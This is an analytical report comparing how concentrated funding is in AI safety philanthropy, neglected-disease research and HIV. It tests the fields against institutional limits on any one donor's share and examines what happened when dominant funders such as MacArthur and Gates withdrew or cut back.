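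Other attempts to measure safety work don't narrow the range much. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* calculates safety's share of the companies' research, but its author doubts that the measure has much to do with what people want to know. A share of published papers can't be converted into dollars, and companies have more reason to publish safety findings than methods competitors could copy.

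*Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki article, cites a model that puts current safety research spending at about $500 million a year. That is less than Manifund's count of philanthropy alone, so the model must use an older year or a narrower definition. The model's recommended level is between $2 billion and $5 billion a year. The $2.15 billion at which Coefficient's share would match Gates's is within that range, but well above the model's estimate of current spending.

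A broader definition of safety could still produce a much larger total. Companies pay people to stop chatbots from giving dangerous instructions, to secure their systems against theft and to make products reliable enough to sell. If all of that work counted as AI safety and cost $5 billion a year, Coefficient's share would be about 7 percent. Outsiders can't check such a figure, because a company can count the same engineer's salary as safety or product development.

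G-FINDER excludes products that companies would develop anyway, which is a reason to use the lower estimates of corporate AI safety work. A similar test for AI would remove much of the work that companies do because customers demand it. It would probably keep research on whether future systems might deceive their developers, which has less immediate commercial value. Comparing all corporate AI safety work with G-FINDER's total would make Coefficient look less important than Gates, partly because only G-FINDER's total is filtered.

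Gates is also the second-largest funder of neglected-disease research when all sources are counted, behind the NIH, which provides 44 percent. Coefficient would have the same share of AI safety funding if companies and governments spent about $368 million on it (our calculation: 409 ÷ 0.438 − 566), which is close to the low case. In the middle and high cases, Coefficient's share is smaller than the NIH's. So AI safety probably depends more on its largest philanthropist than neglected-disease research does, but it may depend less on its largest funder of any kind.

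Under the 2026 forecasts, it would take more company and government spending to bring Coefficient's share down to Gates's level. Coefficient expects to give about $1 billion of the $1.852 billion in philanthropy, so companies and governments would have to spend $3.5 billion. If they spent only as much as in the three cases above, Coefficient's share of funding from all sources would be between 30 and 45 percent. Its share of philanthropy is falling from 72 to 54 percent, but philanthropy may be growing faster than the field's other funding. Company spending has probably grown too, but nobody publishes the amount.

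The United Nations estimates that $18.7 billion was available for HIV from all sources in 2024, according to KFF, an American health policy organisation. Donor governments gave $8.3 billion that year. KFF's figures imply that the US government gave about $6.7 billion of this, or 36 percent of the total from all sources (our calculation). A philanthropist giving as much as Gilead did in 2020 would have provided 1.5 percent of that total.

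Excluding work in the United States, HIV philanthropy in 2024 equaled about 2 percent of the United Nations estimate of $18.7 billion (our calculation). This is in line with FCAA's statement that public money typically covers 98 percent of the global response. We exclude US work because the United Nations estimate covers only low- and middle-income countries. That work received about $320 million of the $719 million in HIV philanthropy, judging by the increase that FCAA reports. Including it would raise the share to 3.8 percent.

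### Money that outside groups can apply for

A researcher whom the Gates Foundation turns down can apply to the NIH, where other reviewers will judge the proposal. A researcher who wins an NIH grant can stay at a university and publish the results. By contrast, a researcher can work on an AI company's safety team only as an employee, on projects the company approves, and can't provide an independent check on the company's models.

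On the external-funding basis, the NIH supplied about 50 percent of the money for neglected-disease research in 2023 and Gates about 24 percent. The index comes to about 3,100 (our calculation), most of it from these two funders:

49.7² + 24.4² ≈ 2,470 + 595 = 3,065

The Gates figure depends on how the G-FINDER survey classifies the Gates Medical Research Institute. Impact Global Health doesn't state this directly, but the survey almost certainly counts the institute as an outside recipient. Internal spending across the field fell by $146 million in 2023. Public agencies' spending on their own research fell by nearly $90 million and companies' by $55 million, which together account for the whole decline. Gates greatly increased its payments to the institute for tuberculosis vaccine work that year, which would have offset part of the decline if the survey had counted them as internal spending.

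Removing the institute's money makes little difference to Gates's share. Even if Gates paid the whole $133 million in 2023, subtracting it from both Gates's giving and the external total would lower the share only to 21 percent (our calculation, 642 ÷ 3,043).

Almost all the recorded external funding for AI safety is philanthropic. The UK AI Security Institute does much of its work with its own staff, but it also funds outsiders. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000 per project. The programme's total, about $7 million, is a little over a quarter of Coefficient's single grant to BlueDot Impact.

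Adding the $7 million to Manifund's total gives $573 million, of which Coefficient supplied 71 percent. Other public research agencies and some companies also make grants, so the true share is lower.

| Further outside grants from companies and governments | Coefficient's share of external funding in 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| $100 million | 61% |
| $250 million | 50% |
| $500 million | 38% |
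| $1,100 million | 24% |

The two largest amounts would require programmes that should be easy to notice, since funders have to advertise grants to attract outside applicants. NVIDIA's pledge of computing power averages $50 million a year, but it dates from 2026, and G-FINDER would exclude it as a gift in kind. An external share of 55 to 70 percent seems reasonable for Coefficient in 2025, which is well above Gates's 24 percent and probably above the NIH's 50 percent.

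Even this basis makes fields with large public research budgets look less concentrated than they are for groups that can't use government money. FCAA notes that public funds generally don't support HIV advocacy, for which philanthropists gave $149 million in 2023, so an HIV advocacy group gains little from the billions that governments spend on treatment. AI policy groups that campaign for stricter rules on companies are in a similar position, since company money would compromise them and governments rarely pay people to lobby for new laws. The philanthropic share better reflects the funding choices these groups have.

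### Size and age

The three main fields receive similar amounts from philanthropy. AI safety received $566 million in 2025, HIV $707 million in 2020 and neglected-disease research $929 million in 2023. The top donor's share of a field's funding doesn't consistently rise or fall with its size. HIV is in the middle by size but has the lowest share, and tuberculosis research, with only $284 million, is almost as concentrated as neglected-disease research as a whole.

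The gap between the two largest donors explains the differences better than size does. Our calculations, in $ million:

| Field | Largest donor | Second-largest donor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected-disease research, 2023 | Gates, 775 | Wellcome, 109 | 7.1 |
| AI safety, 2025 | Coefficient, 409 | Longview, 60 | 6.8 |
| HIV, 2020 | Gilead, 283 | Gates, 212 | 1.3 |

Gilead's $283 million would have been half of all AI safety philanthropy in 2025. It was 40 percent of HIV philanthropy, where another donor gave nearly as much. The ratio of the largest donor's giving to the second largest's is very similar in AI safety and neglected-disease research. A good part of the difference between the largest donors' shares, 72 percent in AI safety and 83 percent in neglected diseases, therefore comes from donors below the top two. They gave 17 percent of the money in AI safety and 5 percent in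 neglected diseases.

Age seems a more promising explanation, because a young field has had less time to attract a second large donor. FCAA (2023) traces HIV philanthropy to five grants totalling $216,000 in 1983. In 2000, 17 years later, Gates accounted for 52 percent of the total. AI safety's first recorded grants date from 2007, and Coefficient's share was 72 percent in 2025, 18 years later. Its share is forecast to fall to 54 percent in 2026, close to Gates's share of HIV philanthropy in 2000.

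The match is suggestive, but one earlier field can't establish a normal path, and neglected-disease research hasn't followed the same one. Gates's share of its philanthropy was higher in 2023 than in 2020, though the field is much older than AI safety. In HIV, Gilead became a large donor over time, and as a drug company it had both the money and a commercial interest. Neglected diseases by definition offer companies little profit, so a similar donor was unlikely to appear. AI safety is more like HIV in this respect because it has potential donors with fortunes from AI companies.

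AI safety's figure also goes out of date faster because the field's funding is growing so quickly. HIV philanthropy rose only 4 percent between 2021 and 2024, and philanthropic funding for neglected diseases was about the same in 2023 as in 2020. AI safety philanthropy is set to roughly triple in one year, even excluding the two funders with no 2025 figures (our calculation: 1,742 ÷ 566 = 3.1). AI safety's 2025 share may therefore already be inaccurate in 2026, even though the 2023 share for neglected-disease research is still fairly accurate.

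### Which errors would reverse each comparison

The three bases answer different questions, and a different mistake could overturn the result on each.

| Basis | Question | Comparison | Error that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | How dependent are groups that can't take public or company money? | Gates 83%, Coefficient 72% | Manifund overstated the other funders' giving by nearly a factor of two |
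| External-funding | How many other places can a research group apply to? | Coefficient at most 71%, NIH 50% | Manifund missed about $250 million in grants from any source |
| All-sources | How much work would continue without the largest philanthropist? | Coefficient 20–45%, Gates 19% | Companies and governments spent more than $1.6 billion |

The first error is unlikely. Private donors alone could account for the second, since by our calculation Coefficient's climate comparison implies $125 million to $425 million of giving that Manifund hasn't listed. The third depends mostly on how much the AI companies spend and which of their employees count as safety staff, and only the companies have the records to work that out.

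## Limits that institutions set on one donor's share

No institution has set a limit on how much of a research field one donor may fund. Existing limits apply to single budgets, such as those of an international health fund, the United Nations or a charity. Coefficient's 72 percent share of AI safety philanthropy in 2025 and Gates's 83 percent share in neglected diseases would both exceed all of these limits. But most of the limits came from bargaining over who should pay, or from tax and competition law, rather than from evidence about how much dependence on one donor is safe.

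### One third of the Global Fund

From 2004 until March 2025, the U.S. Code capped the American contribution to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria at 33 percent of all contributions, not counting any from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank's main lending arm. The president could suspend the cap in a health emergency that threatened national security, but had to tell Congress why other governments could not give enough.

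Congress wanted American money to draw in more from other donors, and it did not want the US to become the predominant donor, according to KFF's *The U.S. & The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria* (2024). The one-third limit may also partly reflect a sense of fair shares. Aidspan's *US Unlikely to Contribute is Full Global Fund Pledge* pointed out in 2004 that one third matched both America's share of past contributions and its share of the world's national income.

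The cap took effect almost at once. Congress had set aside $547 million for the fund in 2004, and the Associated Press reported that the US gave other countries until the end of September to pay more, or the fund would lose $120 million. In the end the US held back $87.8 million, as Copson (2004), in *HIV/AIDS International Programs*, recorded. Taking that year on its own, we can work out how far short the other donors fell (our calculation, in $ million):

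Needed from others to release the full amount: 546.7 × 67 ÷ 33 = 1,110

Enough to release what the US paid: 458.9 × 67 ÷ 33 = 932

Shortfall: 1,110 − 932 = 178

Other donors gave $178 million too little, so the fund also lost $88 million from the US, at least temporarily. Congress carried the US money over to 2005, still subject to the cap.

KFF counts this as the only time the US formally invoked the cap. But the cap also lowered what the US budgeted in the first place. For 2023 to 2025, the US pledged up to $6 billion, which required $12 billion from other donors. They pledged just over $9.8 billion, so the US commitment dropped to about $4.9 billion, according to Friends of the Global Fight (2026), a group that lobbies for the fund in Washington. The $2.2 billion shortfall from other donors therefore led to a total shortfall of about $3.3 billion (our calculation).

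*Why the US commitment to the Global Fund has cratered* (Green, 2024) reported that the president's yearly budget request for the fund fell from $2 billion to $1.2 billion as a result, and that the administration did not try to move the difference to similar programmes. Chris Collins, who heads Friends of the Global Fight, argued that the US could give more because it had not always given its full third since 2004 and could now make up some of the shortfall.

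A cap can therefore lower a dominant donor's share either by leading others to give more to unlock the dominant donor's money or by leading that donor to give less. The percentage is the same in both cases, but patients are worse off when the dominant donor gives less.

The legal cap lapsed on 25 March 2025 and will stay lapsed unless Congress writes it into new legislation (KFF, *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review*, 2025, updated August 2026). The government still uses the ratio by choice. It pledged $4.6 billion for 2026 to 2028 on the old terms of $1 for every $2 from others (RESULTS, *U.S. recommits to 1:2 match for Global Fund*, 2025), and the administration's budget request for 2027 repeats the 33 percent limit (KFF, *Global Health Funding in the FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*). A year earlier, the administration had proposed a limit of 20 percent, or $2.4 billion over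 three years, but Congress funded the first instalment of the larger pledge (KFF, 2026).

The US pledge is 36 percent of the $12.68 billion that all donors together promised. Other donors would have to add about $1.1 billion to meet the two-to-one ratio (our calculation: 4.6 × 2 − 8.08).

### Twenty-two percent of the United Nations budget

The strictest limit is the ceiling on the share of the UN's regular budget that any one country pays. The General Assembly set it at 22 percent in resolution 79/249. That resolution governs dues for 2025 through 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*. Dues depend mainly on national income, with reductions for poor and indebted countries. The ceiling mostly benefits the United States, which would otherwise owe more.

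The maximum American share fell in steps from about 40 percent to 33.3 and then 25, according to *Political Economy of the UN Financing*. In December 2000, the General Assembly lowered it to 22 percent as American officials tried to satisfy conditions that Congress had set for paying the country's overdue contributions (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Congress then wrote the same limit into the U.S. Code, which bars the State Department from paying more than 22 percent. The ceiling fell because the largest payer wanted a smaller bill, so it is little evidence of how much the UN could safely take from one country.

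American law also sets different limits for different UN bodies. It caps the US share of the Food and Agriculture Organization's budget at 33.33 percent (U.S. Code, *Authorization of appropriations for payment of United States expenses in Organization*). The cap for peacekeeping is 25 percent, but the UN bills the US for 26.15 percent. This gap has added to a growing US debt, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarises a report to Congress.

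The ceiling doesn't stop a second member from owing almost as much as the largest. In 2026, the US owes 22 percent of the regular budget, China 20 percent and Japan 6.9 percent. The top-two share is 42 percent, although the HHI is still below 1,300 however the other members divide the rest (our calculation). A donor with a 22 percent share can also still do harm by falling behind on its dues. By the end of September 2026, the US was $1.31 billion behind on the regular budget, about 21 months of its dues (our calculation: 1.31 ÷ (3.45 × 0.22) = 1.7 years).

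The rule is hard to apply to philanthropy because UN dues are compulsory. When the General Assembly lowers one country's rate, it raises what the others owe, so the total budget doesn't change. If a similar rule stopped Gates from funding part of malaria research, nobody could require Wellcome to make up the difference.

### The American test for public charities

Under US tax law, a charity that relies on donations normally counts as a public charity if at least one third of its support, measured over five years, comes from governments and the general public. A charity that fails this test may become a private foundation, which faces stricter rules and a tax on its investment income. Under the Treasury's regulations, gifts from any one private donor count as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. Money from governments and from other publicly supported charities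 usually counts in full.

Take a charity with a budget of $10 million a year, or $50 million over the five years. The 2 percent limit is $1 million. One donor gives half the money, $25 million, and only $1 million of that counts. If thousands of small donors give the other $25 million, public support is $26 million, or 52 percent, and the charity passes easily. If five donors give $5 million each instead, only $1 million counts from each of them:

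(1 + 5) ÷ 50 = 12%

The charity now fails the one-third test, even though its top donor's share hasn't changed. It can still qualify through a fallback for charities with at least 10 percent public support, but it must then show other signs of being public, such as a continuing effort to raise money widely and a board that represents the community.

This test is the most tolerant of a single dominant donor among the limits discussed here. A charity could get up to 68.7 percent of its money from one person and still pass if all the rest was public support (our calculation: 100 − 33.3 + 2). The test is used to decide which charities have broad enough support to be exempt from the rules for private foundations, and it doesn't measure what would happen if the largest donor left. A charity can also pass without being independent. Donor-advised funds are held by public charities, so their grants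 have generally counted in full as public support, even when one wealthy person recommended all of them.

Still, the method is a useful one to borrow for a field, because it gives credit for a long tail of small donors. Suppose each funder on Manifund's list were one private donor. For 2025, 2 percent of the $566 million total is $11.3 million. The five largest funders count for that much each, and the other three count in full (our calculation, in $ million):

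(5 × 11.3 + 10 + 6 + 1.2) ÷ 566 = 13%

For neglected-disease philanthropy in 2023, Gates and Wellcome count for $18.6 million each and the smaller donors' $45 million counts in full:

(2 × 18.6 + 45) ÷ 929 = 9%

Both AI safety and neglected-disease research fall far short of a third. The AI safety score is probably too low, since some funders pool money from many people. Neglected-disease research exceeds a third once we include all sources, because governments supply 63 percent of the total, all of which would count.

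### Half of a grantee's budget

AI safety has its own informal standard. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want to get only a minority of their money from any one source. Coefficient does not say how many of them meet this standard or what percentage they set as the limit.

Its reason is mostly about credibility, especially in policy work. A conservative group benefits from donors whom people recognise as conservative, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. Money from the wrong source can weaken a group's argument, a problem that a charity handing out mosquito nets doesn't face.

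Such a target can act as a matching offer that nobody announced. Consider an organisation that wants to spend $10 million and will take no more than half from Good Ventures. It must raise $5 million elsewhere. If it finds only $3 million, it can accept only $3 million from Good Ventures, and its budget is $6 million. Being $2 million short elsewhere has cost it $4 million. A new donor who then gives $1 million makes it possible for the group to accept another $1 million from Good Ventures, so the budget grows by $2 million. (A strict minority would require slightly more than half from elsewhere.)

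The size of the match depends on the limit. These are our calculations for the same organisation.

| Most it will take from one donor | Must raise elsewhere to spend $10 million | Unlocked by each outside dollar | Budget if it raises only $3 million elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | $7.8 million | $0.28 | $3.8 million |
| One third | $6.7 million | $0.50 | $4.5 million |
| Half | $5.0 million | $1.00 | $6.0 million |
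| Two thirds | $3.3 million | $2.00 | $9.0 million |

The second row is the Global Fund's old arrangement, in which every $2 from others released $1 from the US.

Coefficient puts the match at roughly $1 for $1 and cites it as one reason outside donors can often find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It has also sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches to push grantees to find other donors. Coefficient is asking for donations here, so it has reason to put the case strongly, but the arithmetic is sound if the group really turns down money above its limit and Good Ventures' extra dollar is new to the field. The first condition is hard to meet when the alternative is laying off staff. The second fails if Good Ventures would otherwise have given the dollar to another safety group, because the outside donor has then only redirected it.

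### Merger thresholds and the single buyer

Both fields are far above the 1,800 points at which US regulators call a market highly concentrated. Regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points, and the companies have to show otherwise.

Donors sell nothing, but a bigger difference is how concentration comes about. A merger removes a rival. A field usually becomes more concentrated because somebody gave more money. Imagine ten donors who each give $10 million, for an HHI of 1,000. An eleventh arrives with $100 million:

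50² + 10 × 5² = 2,750

The index has risen by 1,750 points, yet every grantee can still apply to the ten old donors and can now apply for another $100 million. If the new donor leaves, the field loses half its money, but the index falls back to a level considered healthy. In neglected-disease research, Gates's funding increase in 2023 raised the philanthropic HHI by about 360 points (our calculation), more than three times the increase that counts against a merger.

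The analogy fits better when grantmakers combine. If Longview gave Coefficient the $200 million it expects to direct in 2026, total funding would stay the same, but applicants would have one fewer place to apply and the HHI would rise by about 1,170 points (our calculation: 2 × 54.0 × 10.8). New donors have a similar but smaller effect when they give through Coefficient but could have set up on their own.

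A defender of the antitrust comparison can also reply that donors are buyers, since they pay independent groups for research. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony, and American merger guidelines cover buyers too, including employers who compete for the same workers. If only one funder can pay for a group's work, a rejection may close the group, and the group has a strong incentive to plan projects that funder will like, even if the funder intends neither effect.

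This reply seems right about the lack of alternatives but weaker about the rest. A company with no rival buyers holds down what it pays and buys less than it otherwise would, because it keeps the savings. A foundation with a fixed budget has no profit to protect, and if it bargains salaries down it can fund more projects. The harm is more likely to be in which research gets done than in how much. AI companies, universities and governments also hire individual researchers, so the problem mainly affects independent organisations. When funders decide separately, a harmful project can go ahead if only the most optimistic of them supports it, which is a reason to be wary of having fifty large funders, though hardly of having three.

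So monopsony is a good reason to calculate a field's HHI, but it doesn't justify the 1,800 line.

### Applying the limits to whole fields

The table shows each limit beside the philanthropic figures for AI safety, neglected diseases and HIV. We calculated the public-support scores using the method above.

| Limit | AI safety, 2025 | AI safety, 2026 forecast | Neglected diseases, 2023 | HIV, 2020 |
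|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations: no more than 22% | 72% | 54% | 83% | 40% |
| Global Fund: no more than 33% | 72% | 54% | 83% | 40% |
| Coefficient's grantees: less than half | 72% | 54% | 83% | 40% |
| Public charities: at least one third public support | 13% | 19% | 9% | at most 28% |
| Merger control: highly concentrated above 1,800 | 5,400 | 3,300 | 7,100 | 2,600 |

AI safety and neglected-disease philanthropy fail all five tests, and AI safety would still do so in 2026. But HIV philanthropy, which had two donors of similar size and hundreds of smaller ones, fails four of them, so limits this strict can't separate an unusual field from an ordinary one. The results also depend on whether a donor's share is measured against philanthropy alone or all funding. Gates's 19 percent of all neglected-disease funding is within even the UN ceiling.

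Enforcing a limit across a field would reduce its total funding unless other donors gave more. If every AI safety group had refused to take more than half its money from Coefficient in 2025, Coefficient could have given at most $157 million, the amount that everyone else gave, and groups would have turned down the other $252 million. In neglected diseases, the same rule would have excluded $621 million of Gates's $775 million. A one-third limit would have left room for only about $79 million from Coefficient and $77 million from Gates (our calculations). The UN avoids this by billing its other members, and the Global Fund could at least call a pledging conference, but a research field has no central body to do either.

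One donor's share of a field's funding is also a poor guide to how many organisations exceed a limit. Suppose one donor pays the whole $70 million budget of a large institute, and thirty small groups spend $1 million each without taking anything from that donor. The donor's share of the field is 70 percent, above every limit in the table, but only one of the 31 organisations exceeds those limits. That one might be a laboratory the donor set up for its own purposes, as the Gates Foundation did with its medical research institute. Checking whether AI safety groups exceed the limits written for organisations would require each group's accounts.

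## What happened when dominant funders cut back or set the agenda

Limits on one donor's share of a field's funding are based on the assumption that depending on a donor is harmful. If so, losing its largest funder should hurt a field more when that funder supplied more of the money. Few such withdrawals are well documented. The most fully documented is the MacArthur Foundation's exit, at the end of 2023, from nuclear security, a field in which non-profits do research and advocacy to prevent nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons.

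### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* puts the foundation's nuclear giving since 1984 at roughly $550 million, across nearly 2,000 grants. In 2015, the foundation set out to end the production of material usable in nuclear weapons and eliminate existing stockpiles within a decade. Consultants later found no "clear line of sight" from this strategy to its long-term aims in the time allowed. In February 2021, MacArthur told grantees that it would leave the field.

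This puzzled the Arms Control Association, which asked in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* why the board had not chosen a more realistic nuclear goal. MacArthur was giving the association $400,000 a year, a quarter of its $1.6 million budget.

MacArthur softened its exit with about $30 million in final grants over three years. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers nearly $26 million of this. Half went to ten anchor organisations as flexible support. The other half paid for bringing new people into the field, rethinking the theory of nuclear deterrence, and studying the security risks of building more nuclear power stations.

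The evaluators interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. All ten anchor organisations had tried to raise money elsewhere, and nearly half had raised some. Most still doubted they could carry on as before. Most were anxious but hopeful, while a couple were confident and a couple said their organisation or the field was in crisis. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of its final grants on attracting newcomers, some of whom may have trained for jobs that its exit helped to remove.

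These findings are early and may favour MacArthur, which commissioned the evaluation. The interviews ended seven months after the programme did, when some groups may still have had final grants to spend.

Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets* reported similarly mixed reactions. Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called MacArthur's withdrawal disruptive but was grateful to have three years to prepare. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had not expected it, but his organisation was stable and he said "we'll adjust accordingly". Some leaders said MacArthur's money was too small a part of their budgets for its loss to threaten their organisations' survival.

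MacArthur was also winding down programmes on criminal justice, climate and Nigeria in much the same way, so they offer a useful comparison. Inside Philanthropy found the most acute problems in nuclear security. In American criminal justice reform, MacArthur had supplied 25 percent of foundation money between 2014 and 2018, and new donors were arriving. In climate, it gave $458.7 million over about a decade. That is roughly $46 million a year, or at most about half a percent of annual philanthropic giving to the field (our calculation, in millions of dollars: 46 ÷ 9,000).

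The field where MacArthur had a large share seemed to suffer most, but it also had the fewest other funders, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The criminal justice and climate programmes were also still making payments when their grantees gave these interviews.

### Forty-five percent or $5 million a year

MacArthur estimated that it provided about 45 percent of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues, mainly in the United States. But Alexandra Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected its exit to leave a gap of only about $5 million a year. Toma used data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of grantmakers, which put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from MacArthur.

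The two estimates measure different things (our calculations, in $ million):

MacArthur's share on Toma's figures: 15 ÷ 47 = 32%

Total implied by MacArthur's estimate: 15 ÷ 0.45 = 33

Gap after expected new money: 15 − 10 = 5

The figures differ partly because MacArthur's denominator was money for civil society groups, mostly American ones, while Toma's was private nuclear funding more broadly. The rest of the difference comes from Longview Philanthropy, which planned to start giving about $10 million a year. Toma subtracted that sum from the loss, so her $5 million was the gap she expected to remain after Longview had filled most of it.

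MacArthur's share also depends on the year chosen. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, gives totals of $83.7 million for 2018 and $33.5 million for 2020. MacArthur's average of $15 million a year would be 18 percent of the first total and 45 percent of the second (our calculations). The match with MacArthur's own estimate may be a coincidence, and totals for recent years often rise as late reports come in.

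The new donor had far less to give than expected. Longview's $10 million a year was to come from the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to Todd's *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, Longview had already hired two experienced grantmakers, but it was left with around $500,000 to give in 2023. On those numbers, the gap was $14.5 million, nearly three times Toma's forecast (our calculation). Open Philanthropy didn't fill it because it had raised its standard for grants and was concentrating on AI safety and biosecurity.

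Estimates of the loss vary widely, and they make sense only with their assumptions attached.

| Source | What it estimates | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toma | Yearly gap if Longview gives $10 million | $5 million, or 11% of the field |
| Founders Pledge | Yearly gap after Longview's entry and MacArthur's final grants | over $7 million |
| Toma's data | MacArthur's average giving, with no replacement | $15 million, or 32% |
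| Todd | Fall in the whole field's yearly funding | $20 million, or 40% |
| Giving What We Can | Fall in the field's funding | about half |

The second row comes from a rough calculation in Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*. The last comes from Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, a page inviting donations to Longview's nuclear fund. Todd was also asking for donations to that fund. His $20 million figure is more than MacArthur had been giving on average, so it probably includes cuts by other funders.

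Toma herself thought the small headline figure was misleading. MacArthur supported several organisations that had few other major funders, and she predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Nobody has counted the people who left, so the only evidence for her prediction is still a handful of interviews.

### Nuclear funding since 2024

No reliable total exists for the whole field since MacArthur left, but funders' announcements give a rough idea of how much of its funding has been replaced. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) describes Carnegie as the largest private funder in the area. Carnegie organised a group of donors that pledged up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million of its own. That is at most $5.1 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used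 to give (our calculation). Some of this money isn't new, since Carnegie and Longview were already funding nuclear work.

Nearly 500 projects applied to the first round. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the 12 winners, which received $5.44 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says the round drew more than $68 million in promising proposals, so the consortium funded about 8 percent of the promising work by value (our calculation). Open calls always attract more proposals than they can fund, and some of these projects would also have gone unfunded when MacArthur was supporting the field. Still, this much unmet demand makes a gap of only $5 million seem unlikely.

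The replacement money is also more restricted. MacArthur gave many groups flexible support for several years at a time, while the new awards, of $190,000 to $680,000, are for particular projects. Each of the 12 winners had support from Carnegie or Longview, and six had support from both. Members of the group make their own funding decisions, so one application reaches several funders, but the field still relies on Carnegie and Longview.

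Nuclear security began losing donors long before MacArthur left. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) quotes a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation left in the following decade. MacArthur's share was high partly because it stayed when others left. In that situation a high share is a symptom of the field's decline, and it is a mistake to blame the last large donor for damage that began before it left.

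Some people thought MacArthur's exit might do good. SoGive, a charity research group, had spoken to experts about filling the gap, and replied to Todd that a minority of them saw room for "creative destruction". They thought MacArthur had spent a lot to little effect and that its departure would let in new approaches. Another reply pointed out that the critical evaluation covered only the strategy on weapons material and warned readers not to apply it to the wider field. By April 2025, Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, was hopeful. He told Axios, in *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025), that people might come to see this as the time when the field was "revitalized", though the sums pledged so far don't support that.

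### Gates and the product development partnerships

The Gates Foundation still funds neglected-disease research, but according to Anderson, it cut its grants to product development partnerships (PDPs) by nearly a quarter in 2024. PDPs get almost half their money from the foundation. The following year, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, the partnership behind the new cure for sleeping sickness, cut its research spending by 23 percent.

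Funding for PDPs had already fallen for five years in a row, to a record low in 2023, and governments account for much of that decline, so the first cut may not have caused the second.

| Change in yearly funding | $ million |
|---|---|
| British foreign ministry, all neglected-disease research, 2020 to 2023 | −98 |
| Gates, grants to PDPs, 2023 to 2024 | about −36 |
| Britain, grants to PDPs, 2023 to 2024 | +22 |

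We calculated these changes from G-FINDER's figures. Britain gave nearly all of its 2023 funding to PDPs, so most of its earlier cut probably fell on them too. That cut was almost three times the size of the Gates cut. In 2024, Britain's increase offset about three-fifths of the Gates cut, though the money didn't necessarily go to the same partnerships.

Britain is unlikely to keep filling the gap, because it is cutting its total aid to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027. Germany is also planning further cuts to global health funding. The fall in spending at the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative could be a delayed effect of Gates's decision, of government cuts, or of both.

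At the 2026 World Health Summit in Berlin, Veronika von Messling, who heads health and life sciences at Germany's research ministry, called product development partnerships (PDPs) "an amazingly good deal". But she warned that funders could not keep an unspoken promise that any good partnership would find money. Her ministry gave PDPs only $4 million in 2023, and now plans to divide €50 million among five of them over six years, or about €1.7 million each per year (our calculation). These sums are small, so the warning matters mainly as a sign of how governments are thinking.

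Funders at the summit also raised the idea of "natural selection" among the partnerships. This could move money to the most productive ones, but because the Gates Foundation supplied nearly half the funding, it would largely decide which ones survived. A partnership could develop good medicines and still fail because its diseases no longer fitted the foundation's strategy.

### A closure announced twenty years ahead

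Devex reports that the Gates Foundation plans to close by 2045 and could spend up to $200 billion before then. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be $10 billion a year (our calculation), more than twice the $4.5 billion in grants it awarded in 2025. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the $10 billion would also cover staff and running costs. Even so, the plan implies that grantees should receive more money for many years before the funding ends.

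Twenty years is about seven times the notice MacArthur gave, and enough time for governments to plan, for new donors to appear and for PDPs to finish many of the products they are working on. The effective deadline comes sooner for early research, because a new medicine can easily take more than a decade to go from the laboratory to approval. A team starting work in 2035 therefore cannot rely on Gates to pay for its final trials.

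A closing date for the whole foundation also doesn't guarantee any single grantee funding until then. Gates's grants fell by 17 percent between 2024 and 2025 (our calculation), and it made the PDP cut before it announced the 2045 date. Grantees will need to know whether the foundation plans to taper its giving or spend heavily until the last year, which would be much harder on a field that had grown to depend on $10 billion a year.

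### A check from government HIV aid

Government aid for HIV provides a test case outside philanthropy, with far more money and better records. *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025*, a report by KFF and the United Nations AIDS agency, UNAIDS, found that the American share of this aid rose from 59 percent in 2011 to 74 percent in 2025. Total payments then fell by 25 percent in a single year, the largest drop since donors began to scale up HIV aid.

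| $ billion | 2011 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.6 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Other donor governments | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Total | 7.8 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| American share | 59% | 81% | 74% |

We calculated the 2011 total, the American amount for that year and the 2024 share. Before adjusting for inflation, the United States gave about the same in 2025 as in 2011, and its share was higher only because the other governments had halved their giving. As in nuclear security, the field came to depend on one donor largely because others withdrew.

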